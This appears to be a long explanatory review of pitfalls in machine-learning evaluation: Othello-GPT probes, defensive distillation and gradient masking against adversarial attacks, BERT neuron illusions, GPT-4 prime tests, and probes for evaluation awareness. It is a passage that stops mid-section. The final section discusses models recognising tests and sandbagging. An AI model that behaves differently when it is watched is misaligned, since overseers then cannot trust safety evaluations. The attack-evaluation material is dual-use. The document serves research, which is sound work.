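The choice between a linear and a non-linear probe matters only with the colour labels. The linear colour probe does worse than the predictor that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92 percent of the gap between that predictor and a perfect score. Garg's non-linear colour probe scored lower than those in the earlier studies, probably because Garg trained on fewer positions.

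Nanda and colleagues had a weaker baseline, a linear probe on a random network that scored 34 to 37 percent. Always answering "empty" would have scored higher, so something probably went wrong with the probe.

### Choosing labels after the fact

Nanda and colleagues chose their labels knowing that the old ones had failed, which should make a reader a little suspicious. With complete freedom over labels, a researcher could get a linear probe to perfect accuracy on any network by picking an arbitrary direction and labelling each position by whether its activations point along it or against it. Finding a labelling that makes a linear probe work is therefore not evidence of anything by itself.

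The new labels were far from arbitrary. One rule covers all 64 squares, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert the new labels into the old ones. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had also made the general prediction of an underlying linear representation before the result, in a discussion with Wattenberg, who expected a truly non-linear one.

The interventions are even better evidence, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the altered board, however the researchers label the discs. They do not show by themselves whether the network represents the board linearly, since the non-linear method worked almost as well. But adding a single direction per square should not have worked so well if the network's computation needed something more complicated.

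Labelling squares black or white was also a free choice, though it didn't look like one because people see the board that way. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Garg recommends that researchers state the target and the baseline before looking at probe scores. That would limit searching for labels that happen to score well, but it would not have prevented this mistake, since Li and colleagues would surely have chosen black and white in advance. Trying other labels after a probe fails is reasonable, provided researchers then test the new labels on something that played no part in choosing them.

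### Othello models in 2025 and 2026

The linear finding also holds in other networks. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) trained networks on variants of the game, including one that flips only the outermost trapped discs and one that deletes trapped discs. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked in all of them. In networks trained on two variants at once, directions from one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own directions.

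Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided choosing labels by comparing networks with one another. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The models' board features were very similar after alignment. This is evidence that the models share a representation of the board, although they might align partly because they received the same moves.

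"Linear" may still be an incomplete description. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector per square and one per state, and multiplies them together. It reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes. They could also recover the ordinary probes' directions from it, and suggest that these directions are projections of a more organised structure.

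A linear probe can accurately decode information that the network does not use. Hazineh and colleagues could decode the board linearly from a one-layer network, but editing the network's representation of the board did not change its predicted moves to match the edited board.

The training data also affects the results. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. The model accepted a next move after one opening but rejected the same move after another opening that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games, which are unlike serious play, did not have these faults, so it provides the strongest evidence for a world model.

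## Output scale and the apparent success of defensive distillation

Relabelling the board squares changed what a linear probe could decode from Othello-GPT without changing the network. Similarly, rescaling a classifier's logits doesn't change which classes it predicts, but in 2015 it made two image classifiers look almost immune to attack.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, such as a photograph of a car that a network labels "cat" after changes a person would hardly notice. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) defined a network's robustness as the average size, over inputs, of the smallest change that makes it choose a different class. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run a search algorithm, called an attack,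 and report how often it succeeds. A low success rate can mean that the network is robust or that the search is poor.

Most attacks search with gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel affects the network's output or loss. In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute the gradients directly.

### Training at a high temperature

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's output probabilities, usually to get a smaller copy. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the method as a defence. It relies on a version of the softmax with a *temperature* T, which divides every logit z:

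pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Relabel the training images with that network's probabilities.
3. Train a second network on the new labels at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The hypothesis was that the new labels carry information about how classes resemble each other, for example that a badly written 7 looks a bit like a 1. Learning from them should make the second network smoother, so that small changes to an image have less effect on its output.

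Papernot and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). For 100 images from each set, the attack tried to turn each image into each of the nine other classes by changing at most 112 input values. Its success rate collapsed as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
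| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At a temperature of 1, distillation gave little or no protection, so the benefit depended on temperature. This was consistent with the hypothesis, because a low temperature also leaves less information in the labels about resemblance between classes.

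### How the gradients became zero

The softmax at temperature T depends only on z/T, where z is the vector of logits. Training pushes z/T towards its usual size, so the logits grow roughly T times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax receives these large logits at full size.

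Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit of 4 and the wrong class a logit of 1. The wrong class gets a probability of e¹ / (e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.047. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the wrong one. The gradient is about −0.047 for the correct class and 0.047 for the wrong one. An attack combines these with the effect of each pixel on each logit to get a gradient for every pixel.

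After distillation at a temperature of 100, the logits might be 400 and 100. The wrong class then gets a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The standard 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. It also rounds the correct class's probability to exactly 1. Both gradients and the gradients for all the pixels are then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 restores the original gradients.

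The temperature used at test time does not change which class the network chooses. It can therefore affect only whether a search finds the adversarial examples that exist, not robustness as Papernot and colleagues had defined it.

To support their defence, Papernot and colleagues showed mathematically that a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input if the logits are fixed. But the logits grow during training, which roughly cancels the effect. They offered only an "intuition" that the lower sensitivity would persist after the temperature returned to 1, and called for further formal analysis.

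The paper's own measurements contained a hint of the problem. It used 32-bit numbers, which start to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸. At a temperature of 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network. But a network whose output changed that slowly everywhere would give practically the same answer for every image, so it could not have reached this network's accuracy of about 80 percent. The output had to change steeply somewhere, and a tiny gradient at the starting image does not show how far that image is from the steep region.

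### What rescaling restored

In their short paper, Carlini and Wagner adapted the original attack by dividing the logits by T and making two other small changes. On MNIST networks distilled at a temperature of 100, the modified attack succeeded 96.4 percent of the time and changed about 36 pixels per image. It succeeded 86 percent of the time on an ordinary network. Because they made all three changes together, the rise in the success rate from 0.45 to 96.4 percent does not measure the effect of rescaling alone.

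Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), used new attacks that avoid the softmax by working with differences between logits. The attacks succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. Distillation increased the average change needed, measured by Euclidean distance, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR10. Carlini and Wagner wrote that it had "added almost no value". That seems fair with respect to security, although the CIFAR10 figure nearly doubled.

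They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran an old and a new attack on them. The old attack's success fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original study. With the new attack, the size of the change needed to fool a network was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without making the networks more robust.

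Output scale does not explain all of distillation's apparent success. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a simple one-step attack, from 88.03 percent to below 1.5 percent. Dividing the logits by T did not restore the attack's success, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

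A version of the original attack that takes gradients of the logits, bypassing the softmax, also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attributed this failure to the size of the logits too, but scale alone can't explain it. This version ranks pixels by a product of two sums of logit gradients, so multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Distilled networks must therefore differ from ordinary ones in more than scale, even if the difference gives little protection against better attacks.

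These experiments changed the output scale of distilled networks. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) later tested a large scale without distillation in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They enlarged the logits of an ordinary film-review classifier at test time, with no further training. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96 percent. Under attack, its accuracy rose from about 20 percent to between 54 and 66 percent for three of the four attacks, and from 31 to 38 percent for the fourth. A large output scale is therefore enough to create apparent robustness, at least in text classifiers.

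Raina and colleagues also found that this could happen by accident. Normalising gradients during training, as some methods do, made the networks extremely confident. Adding that step to one common defence raised its accuracy under one attack from 27 to 64 percent. Correcting the temperature removed most such gains.

The inventors of defensive distillation accepted the criticism. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel proposed a revised method that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. They also tested it on adversarial examples made on other networks, which do not depend on the defended network's gradients. The error rates were similar to those in white-box tests, which is some evidence that the gradients were now usable. However, they tested only MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

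### Obfuscated gradients in other defences

*Gradient masking* is any defence that leaves attackers without useful gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term *obfuscated gradients*, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, for masking that follows from a defence's design. The cause can be a numerical problem, an operation with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or a computation so deep that gradients vanish or explode.

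"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples, and their claims held up.

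Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks that take many steps.
- Black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails sometimes.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

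Each sign means that a search did worse than it should have, given its information or freedom. One defence in the study, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80 percent accuracy under white-box attack. But the same evaluation found only 67 percent accuracy under black-box attack, which is the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30 percent, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

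The absence of these signs proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, even though the signs do not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues (2019) gave a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It includes ablations of a defence's components, but they warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They asked researchers to design attacks for their particular defence and try hard to break it.

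### Rescaling as a routine test

An *invariance test* changes something that cannot affect the property under study, such as multiplying all logits by a positive constant, and checks that the measurement stays the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, applied this test to a published CIFAR10 defence by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly all gradient entries were zero and a standard attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

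They also designed a loss for attacks that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image it is

DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in order. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give −3/4, and so do logits of 400, 100 and 0. An attack tries to raise this number above zero, which happens only when another class overtakes the correct one.

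Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. One attack uses the standard loss, one uses the DLR loss, and the other two use different methods. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Output scale, badly chosen step sizes and a lack of variety in the attacks had all inflated the earlier figures.

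### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it outside work on defences, running it on 1,024 images per model in a study of privacy. But Yu and colleagues found that rounding errors still cause attacks with the standard loss to overestimate robustness. To correct this, they rescale the logits at each step according to the gap between the two largest, which produced stronger attacks than the DLR loss on three image datasets.

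Some researchers now check their own defences for masking. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images to remove an attacker's changes, includes a null baseline that replaces one defence's gradients with random noise. The attack performed about as well with noise, so the real gradients had apparently given it little useful guidance. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a training method that produced models with strong resistance to attacks using the standard loss but almost no accuracy under attacks using the DLR loss. Accuracy under the DLR loss improved substantially after the researchers added two terms to the training loss, one of which penalised the spread of the logits.

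Output scale is also still used as a deliberate defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a new random number at every query to mislead attackers who can see only the model's scores. This use of scale is more reasonable, because such attackers cannot read the weights and undo the multiplication exactly, but it still does not move any adversarial example further from the original input.

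Masking can occur even when nobody has added a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. One network, trained only on clear cases, became so confident that its gradients were zero at the first step of an attack for all 1,000 test images. Under an attack using the standard loss, its measured accuracy was 100 percent even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, which is enough to turn an empty bubble into a full one. An attack with the same freedom but a two-class version of the DLR loss reduced accuracy to zero.

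## Test data that covered too narrow a range: BERT neurons and GPT-4's prime numbers

The ballot network became overconfident because its training images covered only clear cases. Test data can also be too narrow. Braun and colleagues, for example, tested each toy network only at the sparsity it was trained on. In two better-known cases, one test used a single kind of text, and the other used only questions that had the same correct answer.

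### One neuron with three meanings

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers often run a large collection of text through the network and read the examples that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT's final layer turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

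They used four collections of text: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. In the novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection on its own suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

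To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, and others contained ten random sentences. For a third group, the researchers picked a random direction in the 768-dimensional space and took the ten sentences furthest along it. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

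| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

The random directions are a null baseline, because there is no particular reason to expect BERT to store a concept along a randomly chosen vector. They still produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron encodes a concept. The samples were small, but the gap between 80 and 14 percent is too large to plausibly be chance.

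### Why random directions look meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. A neuron's activation is one of 768 coordinates, so two sentences can match on it and differ on the other 767. Suppose there were only two coordinates and the first was the neuron's activation. The Quora questions that activate the neuron most might be a cluster about songs near (5, 4), while the Wikipedia sentences that activate it most might be a cluster about dated events near (5, −4). Both clusters activate the neuron equally, but they are far apart and have little else in common.

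The four corpora do lie in different regions of the real space. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from.

This explains why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

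- A *global concept* has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point.
- A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own.

They argue that annotators mostly noticed local concepts. As evidence, they compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference was statistically significant overall, but in only two of the four corpora when each was tested separately. This test also cannot distinguish a local concept from a global one. The change in patterns between corpora is stronger evidence, because a global concept's pattern should stay the same.

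A few unusual sentences made the problem worse. The 1 percent of Quora questions furthest from the rest took up 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One of them, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 neurons, so someone who tested BERT only on Quora questions might have concluded that it had dozens of neurons for song lyrics. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 percent of questions.

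Some of BERT's directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common words and punctuation marks, sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four corpora, so a trend found in one corpus had about a one in fourteen chance of appearing in all of them.

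Even so, 1.6 percent of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, compared with about 0.06 percent expected if trends in different corpora were independent. BERT therefore has some global directions, but the words that most often showed these consistent trends were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which are nothing like the themes the annotators had noticed.

### Feature labels in 2025 and 2026

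Many researchers now interpret the features of sparse autoencoders instead of individual neurons. A language model usually labels each feature after reading the examples that activate it most, so these labels can have the same problem.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert one into the other exactly, changing only the script. Karne selected features of Google's Gemma-3-27B that had a label about meaning and responded to a sentence in both English and Russian, then counted how often they failed to respond to the same sentence paraphrased in English or written in Serbian. At the deepest layer tested, they failed to respond to 7.3 percent of English paraphrases, 25.6 percent of sentences in Serbian Latin and 34.6 percent in Serbian Cyrillic.

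Because Karne chose the features for responding to English and Russian, the gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated. This choice does not exaggerate the gap between the two Serbian scripts. The features did capture some meaning, since an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared far more active features than unrelated sentences did (average overlap 0.39 versus 0.13). The labels were mostly right about the concept but did not indicate where each feature stopped tracking it.

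Changing the corpus also affects the scores researchers use to judge labels. Typically, a second language model tries to predict from the label when the feature will be active. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models on two general collections of web text, Wikipedia and computer code. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and counted anything below 0.5 as poor. Across corpora, reliability was between 0.02 and 0.41 for every combination of model and scoring method. Average scores changed much less, so a study that reported only averages would not have revealed the problem.

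The choice of corpus does not explain all of this. A feature may really be specific to one kind of text, and changing the corpus also changes the sample of examples. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, reliability was just as poor. One feature received nearly identical labels from five samples, but the correlation between its predicted and actual activations ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

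Narrow data can also affect which features researchers select. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes a search for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Features that did well on the dataset used to choose them often did poorly on another, even when the autoencoder contained features that worked on both.

Human-written labels can also be too broad. Earlier researchers studied a small language model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and labelled one of its attention heads a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this head on 150 examples of more varied text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them.

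Some interpretability tools are built using a corpus, such as a fitted lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports that fitting the lens on a different corpus can change the top word for the same activations. This weakens an argument by Gurnee and colleagues, who obtained English words from a model's activations on a Chinese prompt and inferred that its intermediate computation was in English. However, the same feature often accounted for the different words, particularly in later layers, so the lenses differed less than their top words did.

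### A test made only of primes

The GPT-4 study had a simpler problem, which was that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On the primes, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

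Suppose a fraction p of the test numbers are prime, and a model correctly labels a fraction a of the primes and b of the composites. Then

accuracy = pa + (1 − p)b

When every number is prime, p is 1 and b has no effect. A model that always outputs "prime" has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 100 percent. One that always outputs "composite" has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0 percent. Neither distinguishes primes from composites, and both would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each.

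In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested composites from the same range as the primes, 1,000 to 20,000. Each composite was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not recognize it as composite from its last digit. They called both versions of both models "equally awful".

Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4's decline was still 33 percentage points, down from 95. A score of 84 percent also seems hard to reconcile with the description "equally awful".

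The likely explanation is that the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites in the range, and about 67 percent of those are even or end in 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit would get these right, along with every prime:

| Method | Primes | Composites | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
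| Last digit only | 100% | 67% | 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The 70 percent figure assumes that the March version of GPT-4 had the same score on primes in both versions of the paper. Its overall score is almost exactly what the last-digit rule would get. That rule would also call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, and the March version called nearly all of them prime. It may have done more than check the last digit, but neither test gives much evidence that it did. Only about 5 percent of composites in the range have no factor below 30, so Narayanan and Kapoor's test was unusually hard, while the revised paper's test was easy to pass with a shortcut.

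Researchers also interpret the model's written reasoning differently. For 19997, which is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139, wrote that none of them divides it and gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor present it as a pretence because the model never did the divisions. For 4323, the model wrote that dividing by 3 leaves a remainder, although 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323.

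### What had changed in GPT-4

The prompt asked the models to think step by step. GPT-4's answers to the prime questions averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, because the June version usually gave only its conclusion. The March version scored 59.6 percent when the prompt did not ask for steps, so skipping the steps probably explains much of the decline.

A second task in the revised paper gives better evidence that this mattered. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 percent in March to 35.2 percent in June, when it usually answered "1". Always answering "1" would have scored about 33 percent, so only the March version clearly did better than a fixed guess.

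That still does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model's capabilities come mostly from its expensive initial training, whereas developers often change its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. The June version might have matched the March version if a different prompt had got it to write out the steps. In their October slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) say that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability. The change could still be as disruptive as a real loss of ability for people who had built software around the old prompts.

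The coding result changed even more. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from the programming website LeetCode and submitted their answers unedited. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had become worse at following the prompt, which asked for only code. It put its code inside formatting marks, which are useful in a chat window but are not valid Python. When the researchers removed the extra text for the revised paper, the March score stayed at 52 percent and the June score rose to 70 percent. With only 50 problems, this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but there is no sign that it had become worse.

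Chen and colleagues therefore shifted their focus to instruction following, but one of their new tests had a similar scoring problem. They asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5 percent in March to 0.5 percent in June. The June version put its answers in brackets but wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter.

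## Prompt format and the detection of evaluation awareness

Formatting can distort probe results as well as automatic scoring, because a probe may learn a prompt's layout instead of the property researchers wanted it to detect. This probably happened in research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them much as it will in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse if it concludes that the simulation has no real consequences. It might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The problem already affects real assessments. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment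 because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A probe can measure evaluation awareness from a model's activations alone, without asking the model whether a prompt looks like a test. Asking is the more obvious method, but the question itself mentions tests and may suggest the idea to the model.

### A probe trained on "yes" and "no"

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their main training set had 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the choices "Yes" and "No". They ran every question twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activations at the answer. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they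 projected the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) onto this direction and averaged the results.

This gave one probe for each of the model's 80 layers. Nguyen and colleagues kept the one that did best on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which includes 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The probe's AUROC was 0.816. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, including every prompt about insider trading. They concluded that current safety tests may already appear artificial to models.

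The training contrast was fairly clean, since both versions of a question have the same layout and differ only in the answer. Layout became a possible confound when Nguyen and colleagues checked the probe on other data. Their test prompts came from benchmarks of school mathematics and difficult academic questions, while their deployment prompts were short instructions and messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. A probe that separates these two groups might respond to the purpose of a prompt, or just to the tidy, self-contained form of an exam question. They noticed some signs of the latter. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and it misclassified some users' mathematics questions as tests. Another of their training sets had the same confound, because it contrasted textbook reasoning questions with real user requests.

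One of the paper's other probes is a more revealing baseline than the random direction. It was trained on true-or-false questions about facts, such as whether cells are the complex units of life. These questions have nothing to do with testing a model, yet at its best layer this probe scored 0.795 on SAD, almost as high as the evaluation-awareness probe's 0.816. Most of the evaluation-awareness probe's score therefore does not depend on its training questions being about evaluation. Choosing the best of 80 layers may be part of the reason, since it favours any direction that happens to separate SAD's prompts, whereas the random direction was tested at only one layer.

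### A power law with exceptions

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used the same 203 questions and SAD to compare 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size as a power law, which would let researchers forecast it in future models.

They scored each model by how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at its best layer. An AUROC of 0.2 therefore counts as much as one of 0.8, even though at 0.2 the probe usually ranks deployment prompts above test prompts. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which gives the search more chances to find a high score.

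Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its results were unusual and Qwen models had reportedly seen benchmark data during training. Those may be good reasons, but the exclusion removed a family whose scores did not rise with model size. Their appendix shows that prompt layout also affected scores. They used the same method to test one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with three chat templates, which are the standard markings around each message. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

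Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to 11 models. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Among Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters had the highest score, 0.873, but did no better than chance when asked directly. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised SAD.

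The trend may still hold in some model families. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got scores of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.81 for Gemma 3 chat models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. But in Gemma 2, using much the same method as Manek, they got the opposite result, with a higher score at 9 billion parameters than at 2 billion. The measure therefore seems too unstable to be a good basis for forecasts about larger models.

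### Crossing context with layout

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a factorial design to separate the context of a prompt (test or deployment) from its layout (benchmark or conversational). This required four sets of prompts:

- **Benchmark tests** came from three standard benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Chats** were users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations.
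- **Rewritten chats** were ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- **Conversational tests** were the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chats, so a probe could have separated them by length. To prevent this, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of chats from each range. This left 1,076 prompts in each set.

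When rewriting the prompts, DeepSeek sometimes filled in an answer, which a real benchmark question would not contain. The probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these leaked answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards, so the leak had made the effect of layout look smaller than it was.

She trained two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The "standard" probe learned only from benchmark tests and chats, where layout and context always go together. The "paired" probe learned from all four sets, so layout alone no longer gave away the label. At layer 24, they classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

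| Prompts | Context | Layout | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Rewritten chats | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational tests | Test | Conversational | 0% | 100% |
| Chats | Deployment | Conversational | 0% | 0% |

Other layers gave nearly the same results. Tone made little difference. When DeepSeek rewrote the chats in a formal academic tone but kept their free-form layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as tests.

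The effect of layout is the average change when the layout goes from conversational to benchmark and the context stays the same. For the standard probe:

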